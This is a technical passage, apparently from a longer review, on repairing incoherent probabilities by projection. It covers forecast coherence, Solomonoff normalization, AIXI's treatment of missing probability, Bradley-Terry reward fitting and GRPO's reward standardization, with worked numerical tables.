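Under squared distance, the repair splits the gap of 0.0334 equally, raising the two narrow bands and lowering the wide band by 0.0111 each. The probabilities become about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Suppose the return then falls between −1 and 0, so the outcome is (1, 0, 1).

| Event | Stated | Squared error | Repaired | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
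| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 0.3600 | 0.4111 | 0.3468 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0.1469 | 0.3944 | 0.1556 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 0.0336 | 0.8056 | 0.0378 |
| Total | | 0.5405 | | 0.5401 |

The total falls by about 0.00037, the squared distance the forecast moved, and it falls by the same amount in the other two outcomes. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, note that the inequality becomes an equality on flat sets without edges. The equality also holds here because the projection lands inside the triangle, not on an edge.

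However, two of the three forecasts got worse. This happens in every outcome, and the third forecast improves by enough to outweigh the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast to a reader who needs only one of the numbers. For example, the forecast for the wide band gets worse whenever the return falls inside it.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The repair depends on the logical relations it is given. If the third question were actually about returns between −1 and 1.1, a return of 1.05 would make only the third event happen. The stated forecasts would then already be coherent, giving the added range a probability of 0.0334. If the return falls in that range, the repair raises the total squared error from 0.3405 to 0.3624, an increase nearly 60 times as large as the reduction in the other cases.

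Mohri and colleagues bound how much the repair can hurt when the ideal answer is slightly outside the valid set. For squared distance, their condition means that the repair still helps if the ideal answer is less than half as far from the valid set as the original forecast.

Projection also doesn't identify which forecast was mistaken. If the narrow bands were right and the wide one should have been 0.7833, projection removes only a third of the error in the wide band and adds an error of 0.0111 to each of the two correct numbers. A developer who trusts some forecasts more than others can give the trusted ones more weight in the distance, so that they move less. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley, 2020) shows that the dominance theorem holds with such weights, but the guarantee then applies to the weighted total.

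Coherence is also a weak test of quality. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Projection does not change such a forecast. In the stock example, it is also coherent to be certain that the return will fall outside both bands. If the return is between −1 and 0, that forecast receives a penalty of 2, compared with 0.54 for the incoherent forecast.

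With infinitely many events, even a coherent forecast can have a larger error than another forecast in every possible outcome. In one of Kelley's examples, a forecaster gives a probability of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ that an unknown whole number is at least $N$, for every $N$ from 0 up. This forecast is coherent, but its total squared error is infinite whatever the number is. A forecaster who is certain that the number is 7 always has a finite total squared error.

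Coherent forecasts always pass the betting test, so an observer who sees only the repaired numbers loses the one warning that doesn't require knowing the outcome. Hess and Levine suggest that high measured incoherence may mean that a language model has no real belief about the claims in question. Projection would make those numbers look like an ordinary forecast, but logging how far it moved them would preserve the warning.

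### How the choice of distance changes the beliefs

The guarantee holds only for the scoring rule that matches the distance used in the repair. If the return is between −1 and 0, the squared-distance repair of the stock forecasts raises their total logarithmic penalty from 1.602 to 1.607. The repair that matches the logarithmic rule uses binary KL instead. It changes the forecasts to about 0.413, 0.396 and 0.809 and lowers the penalty to 1.601.

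The differences can be much larger. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines an epidemiologist, Amira, who gives a probability of 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. As in the introduction, projecting under squared distance adds the same amount to both numbers. Projecting under a generalized form of KL divergence rescales them, multiplying both by the same factor. Projecting under binary KL, which Hess and Levine analyze, shifts the log-odds of both by the same amount.

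| Repair | Pandemic | No pandemic | Squared error if it occurs | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Squared distance | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Binary KL | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Generalized KL | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.39 |

All three repairs are coherent and nearest in some sense, but only the first is guaranteed to reduce squared error. Rescaling increases it by about a third if there is no pandemic. Pettigrew shows that rescaling gives a more extreme result than minimizing squared distance when the two numbers sum to less than 1, and a less extreme result when they sum to more. The gap is wider in the refusal example from the introduction, where rescaling gave "yes" 0.75 but minimizing squared distance would give it only 0.52.

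The choice also matters to anyone who combines forecasts. Pettigrew adds a second expert, Benito, who gives 0.2 and 0.6. Amira's numbers get a weight of 0.4 and Benito's get 0.6. With squared distance, the combined probability of a pandemic is 0.46 whether one repairs or averages first. With rescaling, it is 0.48 if one repairs first and 0.44 if one averages first. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad class of Bregman divergences, only squared distance makes the order irrelevant for ordinary averages. Rescaling has the same property for geometric averages.

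No compromise between distances solves this in general. Mohri and colleagues study models that answer a question and its paraphrase differently, and consider choosing the consistent answer that minimizes the largest distance from the original across a family of divergences. In their counterexample, a model assigns probability 1 to answer 1 for one phrasing and to answer 2 for the other, and the compromise is an even split. If answer 2 is correct, a divergence that heavily weights the response the model got right places the split farther from the truth than the original answers were. They also prove that if the family includes all the quadratic divergences and at least one divergence that is not jointly convex, no repair method can guarantee an improvement under every divergence in the family.

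One way to choose is by where the numbers came from. Hess and Levine prove that if each forecast is a frequency observed in independent trials, the most likely coherent probabilities minimize binary KL with its arguments swapped, weighted by the number of trials. A frequency from a thousand trials then moves much less than one from ten.

### Whether a believer should adopt the nearest coherent beliefs

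The argument for repairing incoherent beliefs assumes that beliefs are better the closer they are to the truth. For any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case, so the holder can detect the defect without new evidence. Pettigrew argues that this also explains why one should move to the *nearest* coherent beliefs, a policy of "minimal mutilation", since that move is sure to increase accuracy.

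Forecasts can become more accurate without becoming fully coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* repairs a large set of forecasts by projecting small groups of them in turn, and proves that stopping after any number of rounds still improves the Brier score, whatever the actual outcomes. The repaired forecasts may be coherent only within each group. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek discusses Julia Staffel's related result that, for any incoherent beliefs, some nudge toward coherence both increases accuracy and reduces the possible sure loss. Konek argues that Staffel's case for why this matters needs a small adjustment.

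The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) collects the main objections. Aaron Bronfman's objection is that the improved beliefs may depend on the scoring rule used to measure accuracy. If several scoring rules are legitimate, beliefs that are a sure improvement under one may risk a large loss under another. Arguably, the believer may then keep their current beliefs.

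Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that the nearest coherent beliefs can contradict the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and assigns 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Since the evidence supports the 0.7, the obvious correction is to lower tails to 0.3. But every alternative with lower squared error whether the coin lands heads or tails changes the 0.7.

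| Heads, tails | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails | Average at the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.60 (stated) | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.510 |
| 0.55, 0.45 (nearest coherent) | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 0.70, 0.30 (matches the evidence) | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.420 |

The correction that fits the evidence has the best average score, but it isn't a sure improvement because it does worse than the stated beliefs if the coin lands tails. A related theorem in the encyclopedia suggests a solution, which is to replace the possible outcomes with the chances that the evidence allows. The valid set here then shrinks to the single point (0.7, 0.3). This guarantees a better expected score under every chance still possible, which is weaker than guaranteeing a better score in every outcome. The weaker guarantee seems right when there is evidence about chances. Projecting onto the coherent set alone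 is therefore a sensible default only for someone who knows nothing about which numbers to trust.

A third objection is that beliefs can affect the events they are about. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether an event happens. If someone believes to degree 0.8 that it will happen and to degree 0.1 that it won't, she makes it happen. Otherwise, she brings about whichever outcome the person considers less likely. Moving to the nearest coherent beliefs, 0.85 and 0.15, therefore raises the person's squared error from 0.05 to 1.445. James Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the dominance argument applies only where beliefs don't influence the outcome, while others reject the argument altogether. Even on the first view, the argument may not apply to a published forecast that changes people's behavior.

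An agent doesn't have to repair incoherent beliefs before learning from new evidence, either. The standard rule for updating is undefined for such beliefs, but *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends one of the main arguments for that rule and derives a standard for updating plans that applies whether or not the starting beliefs are coherent.

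## Proofs about hypotheses whose probabilities sum to less than one

Forecasts can also break the rules of probability when their probabilities sum to less than one. This happens in the general prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method combines the forecasts of every possible program, and some programs stop producing output. The usual repair rescales the remaining probabilities, as masking does. This keeps the main guarantee about prediction, but the result depends on whether one rescales before or after combining the programs. Rescaling can also change which action looks best to an agent that acts on the forecasts.

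### Solomonoff's predictor

Imagine feeding random coin flips, as a program, to a computer that can run any program. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is the computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. The sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed $x$. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024, and shorter programs contribute more. The forecast probability that bit $b$ comes next is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

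Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that one can also write $M$ as a weighted mixture of hypotheses, $M(x) = \sum_i w_i \nu_i(x)$, where each hypothesis $\nu_i$ comes from a program and has a positive weight $w_i$. No term in the sum is negative, so $M(x) \ge w_i \nu_i(x)$ for every $i$, a property called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log w_i$. For a hypothesis with weight $2^{-100}$, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

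The hypotheses include defective ones. Some programs print $x$ and then halt, and others keep running forever without printing anything more, as Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, points out. These programs count toward $M(x)$ but not toward $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so the two continuations have less probability between them than $x$ had. A function like this is a semimeasure, which means that for the empty string $\epsilon$ and every string $x$,

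$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

If both hold with equality, $\nu$ is a measure, an ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes how to sample from a semimeasure one bit at a time. Each step adds a 0 or a 1 with the stated probabilities, or, with the remaining probability, stops and returns the string so far.

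### Why the stopping programs stay in

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that nobody can filter out the defective hypotheses. This rules out the simplest approach, which would be to leave out every program that goes silent. One proof in Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, uses a program that shows the difficulty. It prints a short string, and before printing each further 0 it searches for a number with a certain property. If one search never succeeds, the program prints nothing more. Someone who has waited a million steps can't tell whether the program is stuck or slow, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can tell in general.

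Sterkenburg notes that a mixture of only the computable measures is still mathematically well defined and learns to predict every computable source. But a two-step proof shows that no computer can approximate it from below, meaning with estimates that only rise toward the true value.

1. No computable predictor dominates all computable measures. Suppose one did, and build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, so some hypothesis gives it probability 1, and by dominance the predictor's probability for it must stay above some fixed positive number. But after $t$ bits that probability is at most $2^{-t}$. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.
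2. Any measure that a computer can approximate from below is computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1, so lower bounds on all the others give an upper bound on each one. The two bounds close in on the true value.

A universal predictor that a computer can approximate from below must leave some probability unassigned. Sterkenburg therefore sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, and treats attempts to interpret the missing probability as secondary.

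### Two ways to restore the total

Solomonoff's own repair, now called Solomonoff normalization, starts from $\nu_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon) = 1$ and rescales at every step:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa) = \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\nu(x0) + \nu(x1)}.$$

This is masking with "stop" as the forbidden token, and the feasible mass is the probability that the sequence continues.

The measure mixture removes the programs that don't print forever:

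$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \sum_{|y| = n} M(xy).$$

A program that prints only $k$ bits contributes nothing once $xy$ is longer than $k$, so it drops out in the limit. The total is then below 1 by a constant factor, so a single division corrects it. The result matches the ideal distribution from the discussion of masking, with "runs forever" as the rule for validity. Solomonoff normalization corresponds to masking one token at a time, so it differs from the single division for the same reason that masked text differs from ideal text.

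### Rescaling before or after mixing

Two hypotheses, A and B, each have a weight of 0.5. At every step, A assigns probability 0.5 to both 0 and 1, while B assigns probability 0.2 to 0 and otherwise stops. The raw mixture assigns probability 0.35 to 0 and 0.25 to 1, so 0.40 is missing.

Normalizing this mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583. Normalizing B first instead raises the mixture's probability of 0 to 0.75, because 0 is B's only possible bit and the repaired B gives it a probability of 1. B contributes nothing to the measure mixture, because it has no chance of running forever.

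| Method | Probability that the first bit is 0 | Weight of A after one 0 | Weight of A after five 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then normalize | 0.583 | 0.714 | 0.990 |
| Normalize B, then mix | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.030 |
| Measure mixture, rescaled | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |

The first two methods reach opposite conclusions about A from the same data. A was certain to continue and B had only a 0.2 chance of continuing, so the arrival of another bit favors A by 5 to 1. The bit was a 0, which favors the repaired B by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 2 for A, a probability of 0.714. Normalizing B first discards the evidence from continuing and leaves only the 2 to 1 in favor of B, because it treats B as having given the 0 a higher probability than it did. That would be reasonable only if the observer were sure to receive another bit whichever hypothesis was true.

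The order of mixing and rescaling mattered for Pettigrew's two experts too, whereas a squared-distance repair would give 0.55 here in either order.

Something similar happens in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that predict one another. It uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle completes each program's probabilities before they are mixed, and it may divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. For B, the oracle could give 0 any probability from 0.2 to 1, so the mixture could give 0 any probability from 0.35 to 0.75.

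Meulemans and colleagues object that silent programs then influence the mixture in ways unrelated to their simplicity. They propose a different oracle that leaves the missing probability out. They acknowledge that the arbitrary completions don't prevent convergence to correct predictions for computable environments, and that under their alternative all the agents must share one prior and can't plan optimally over an infinite future.

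*Learning Universal Predictors* considers a repair that fixes a length $n$ and rescales the probabilities of all strings of that length to sum to 1. Its drawback is that the probability of the first bit then depends on $n$. In the example, the probability that the first bit is 0 is 0.583 for $n = 1$, 0.519 for $n = 2$ and 0.504 for $n = 3$, and it approaches the measure mixture's 0.5 as $n$ grows.

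### What normalization preserves and what it costs

Solomonoff normalization never lowers a string's probability ($M_{\text{norm}}(x) \ge M(x)$), for the same reason that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that is valid. Since $M$ dominates every hypothesis, $M_{\text{norm}}$ does too, and Leike and Hutter conclude that $M_{\text{norm}}$ predicts as well as $M$. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* adds that multiplying the probabilities of all possible next symbols by the same factor doesn't change which prediction has the lowest expected loss. However, normalization can make convergence faster or slower.

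Normalizing each hypothesis before mixing never lowers a probability, and neither does normalizing the mixture, so dominance gives no reason to prefer one order over the other. In the example, normalizing B first gives a better forecast if the next bit is 0 (0.75 against 0.583) and a worse one if it is 1 (0.25 against 0.417). Both methods keep the total penalty within one bit of A's. But normalizing each hypothesis separately fails for any hypothesis that is certain to stop, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Normalizing $M$ never causes this problem, because every finite string has a program that prints it.

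The repair makes the probabilities harder to compute. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The running total never falls, so it is always a valid lower bound. A quantity is limit computable if a computer can produce estimates that may move up or down but eventually settle on it. Nobody can then tell how far off the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter classify the versions of $M$ as follows.

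| Version | Probability of a whole string | Forecast of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Computable from below | Limit computable |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture, rescaled or not | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

The proof of the last row covers only particular choices of the universal computer. Unlike the other rows, this one requires knowing which programs print forever.

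After normalization, the probabilities of whole strings can therefore no longer be approximated from below. Normalization doesn't change this classification for next-bit forecasts, because each forecast is a ratio of two rising estimates and could already move up or down.

Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts limit computability wouldn't simply mix all limit-computable measures. Part of the answer is Hutter's proof that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. The mixture would therefore not itself be limit computable.

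Normalized forecasts, like masked ones, don't show how much probability was missing. Logging the missing amount would help, but at any finite time a computer can't distinguish programs that have stopped producing output from slow ones.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

The gap matters more when an agent chooses actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture in which each hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. It picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

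*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They consider "death" a natural name because an agent that receives no further observation can't act again. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would in a repaired environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent death state with a reward of zero. The zero follows from the formula for expected reward, which has no term for what happens after the environment stops.

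This is why adding a constant to all rewards can change the agent's behavior. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight on the reward at step $t$, with the weights summing to 1, and let $S_t(\pi)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is still receiving rewards at step $t$. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the policy's value to

$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V(\pi) + c \sum_t \gamma_t\, S_t(\pi).$$

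If no probability is missing, the sum is 1 for every policy, so all values shift by $c$ and the ranking of policies stays the same. Otherwise, a positive $c$ favors policies that survive longer, and a negative $c$ favors policies that end sooner. Martin and colleagues prove the extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

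Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, these values become 0 and 1/3, so the agent switches to the risky action.

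Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

They also prove that survival makes the agent more confident that it will keep surviving. Suppose its hypotheses include a risky environment and the normalized version of that environment, which never ends. Each time the agent survives a step with a 10% risk of death, the odds of the risky version against the normalized one are multiplied by 0.9. After 20 steps, they have fallen to about 12% of their starting value. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that. So even if a designer doesn't normalize the probabilities, AIXI's beliefs approach the normalized environment along the path it actually takes. It can still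 believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

The value formula used here counts rewards received before the environment ends. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that an older definition of AIXI counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues without further rewards. An agent that is optimal under the older definition chooses the tiny reward, while one that is optimal under their newer definition chooses the reward of 1. The newer definition also allows a limit-computable agent that comes arbitrarily close to optimal. For some universal computers, the older definition allows no such agent.

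Missing probability can be interpreted as the chance of death, and for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure that represents it. But the missing probability in Solomonoff's mixture may not track danger. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with an agent's death. Sterkenburg also objects that, since supporters of the method say any prediction problem can be encoded as a sequence of bits, the end of the world could be encoded in the sequence too if it is a possible event.

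### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. A program that stops producing output may have failed to make a prediction rather than predicted an end. On this reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Under the raw mixture of A and B, 0 has a probability of at least 0.35 and 1 has a probability of at least 0.25, so the probability of a 0 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.75.

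Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't sum to one, as the agent's rule for acting on a set of distributions. For the semimeasures here and a bounded utility function, the integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation the agent could experience.

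Whether the safe or the risky action is better depends on the reading. Each cell shows the value of always playing safe, then the value of always taking the risk.

| Reward for safe, risky | Death | Ignorance, worst case | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 2.33 | 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 0.67 | 1, 1.33 | 1, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 | 0, 1 |

The better action depends on the constant under the death reading but not under the worst-case reading, because the worst possible reward shifts with the others. The two readings agree in the bottom row because the lowest possible reward there is zero, which is also the implicit reward for death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings always agree if rewards are nonnegative and can be zero.

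Normalization favors the risky action in every row, and by the widest margin, because it removes the danger completely. If the gap stood for death, normalizing means planning as though survival were guaranteed. If it stood for ignorance, normalizing picks the distribution in the set that divides the missing probability in proportion to the existing probabilities. For A and B, that gives 0.583 out of a range from 0.35 to 0.75. Either way, normalizing imposes an interpretation of the gap that can't be recovered from the normalized numbers alone.

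The ignorance reading has some advantage in computability. If the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and computable from below, and the probabilities of histories are computable from below, then the worst-case value is also computable from below. Under the death reading, the value generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that the result doesn't directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, which require only computability in the limit. They also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalization might be a better answer.

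## Proofs and tests about fitting and rescaling rewards

Rescaling a forecast can change how an agent acts on it, but repairing a reward has a broader effect because training shapes the whole policy around the repaired reward. Two such repairs are standard in training language models: fitting a single score to pairwise preferences, and standardizing the rewards within a group of sampled answers. Developers also repair reward functions deliberately after an agent has learned to exploit them.

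### When one score per option can fit

The common reward model from the introduction is the Bradley-Terry model. With a score $r_i$ for each option $i$, the probability that an evaluator prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The log odds of the preference, $\ell_{ij} = \log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)}$, then equal $r_i - r_j$. The valid set is therefore every table of preferences whose log odds are differences between scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a table belongs to this set if and only if its log odds sum to zero around every cycle of options:

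$$\ell_{12} + \ell_{23} + \dots + \ell_{k1} = 0.$$

If the log odds in a table are differences between scores, they sum to zero around every cycle, because each score in the cycle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can set one option's score to 0 and find any other score by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons between the two options. Every such chain gives the same total.

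Preferences can fail this test without being circular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C, but the log odds around the cycle sum to 0.41 instead of 0. For an exact fit, A would have to beat C 69% of the time.

### The rankable part and the circular part

Developers fit the model whether or not the test holds. Maximum likelihood then picks the scores whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the observed ones. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that this makes the fit a projection. The observed preferences are the first argument of this divergence, whereas masking puts the repaired distribution first.

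The combinatorial Hodge decomposition shows what the projection removes. It splits the log odds into two parts:

$$\ell_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}.$$

The rankable part, $s_i - s_j$, is the difference between two options' scores, with one score per option. If every pair counts equally, $s_i$ is the sum of option $i$'s log odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. The circular part, $c_{ij}$, sums to zero for each option, so it favors none of them overall. Okahara and colleagues explain that the two parts are orthogonal and that the split is unique when it covers every pair.

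If three options form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, each has log odds of 0.85 against one rival and −0.85 against the other, so every $s_i$ is zero and the preferences are entirely circular. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the equal scores mentioned in the introduction because it matches each option's predicted number of wins to the actual number. Each option wins 0.7 of its comparisons with one rival and 0.3 with the other, which adds up to 1, the same total as if every comparison were a coin toss. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which removes the cycle.

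### A fit that reverses the ranking

The circular part can also change which option comes first. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The better option wins every pairing, but B beats C by much more than A does.

| Comparison | Observed | Rankable part only | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 43% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 79% | 75% |

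The fit ranks B above A. When each pair is compared equally often, it orders the options by total wins, and B beats C often enough to outweigh its losses to A.

Xing traces such patterns to limited attention. In this model, the log odds are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a bias, such as one toward the first answer shown. If there is no bias and every comparison gets the same attention, the scores are the true rewards rescaled. If attention varies, for example because C's faults are easier to notice next to B than next to A, the log odds generally stop summing to zero around cycles.

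The main theorem about the fit concerns preferences close to 50%. With more data, the fitted scores approach the rankable part, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the largest log odds. Because of the weighting, the learned reward depends on which comparisons a developer collected as well as on what people value. The KL divergence between the actual and fitted preferences is about one eighth of the average squared circular part. For the 70% cycle, this approximation gives 0.090, and the exact value is 0.082.

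Xing proves that many different combinations of reward, attention and bias produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help identify the right one. For example, a probability near 50% can mean that two answers are equally good or that evaluators missed a large difference between them.

Xing tested 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. So no single set of scores explains the votes, but the best set loses only about 0.0034 bits per comparison, some of it from noise, compared with 0.12 bits for the 70% cycle. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, which can produce a circular part even if no single voter has circular preferences.

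Response times may help to tell close calls from overlooked differences. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays, but annotation platforms typically record response times already.

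### Models that keep the cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector $v_i$ for each response. In two dimensions, the log odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = v_{i1} v_{j2} - v_{i2} v_{j1}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ flips the sign, as it should. If every vector has the same second coordinate, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. But three vectors of length 0.99 that point 120 degrees apart reproduce the 70% cycle. With enough dimensions, the model can represent any table of log odds, and it still needs to process each response only once.

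The researchers built four datasets that contain cycles of preferences. In one such cycle, honest responses are preferred to truthful ones, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. This model predicted 100% of the preferences in these datasets correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a base model of 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion.

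Keeping the cycle means giving up a single best answer, so training needs a different goal. Zhang and colleagues train a policy to beat an opponent, usually an earlier version of itself. With the smaller preference model and their own training method, the final policy won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4-turbo, compared with 44.2% when Bradley-Terry scores guided the training. But its responses were about a fifth longer, and after correcting for length, its win rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for Bradley-Terry.

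### Standardizing rewards within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and gives each a reward $R_i$. It then replaces the rewards with advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

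This step is also a projection. The valid set is all lists of numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the advantages are the member closest to the rewards in straight-line distance. If all the answers earned the same reward, every member is equally close and the formula divides by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

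The repair discards the scale of the rewards. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and 1, as do rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, but four correct answers get 1 each.

### The objective that the division creates

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a given prompt. Without normalization, the expected update is the gradient $\nabla p$, so training maximizes the average success probability. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive how normalization changes this objective. The argument is simplest for a very large group, whose rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

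1. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so a reward that is the same for every answer has no effect on average.
2. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
3. This factor is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right).$$

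GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the average of $p$. The table shows how much a small gain in success probability counts at different starting values of $p$. The column for groups of eight comes from Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups. The last column is for an algorithm that samples until it has enough correct answers and trains only on those, which maximizes $\log p$.

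| Success probability | No division | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, groups of 8 | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.11 |

In the limit of large groups, one percentage point of success rate on a prompt solved 10% of the time counts as much as 1.67 points on a prompt solved half the time. With groups of eight, this falls to 1.25 points. At a 10% success rate, 43% of these groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. GRPO's weighting is symmetric, so prompts the model almost always solves get the same extra weight as prompts it almost never solves.

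The change in objective may not affect where training ends. If the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, $p = 1$ everywhere is optimal under all four columns. The weights matter when getting better at one prompt makes the model worse at another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the plain success probability, although they expect the best choice to vary by task.

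### The division as a step size

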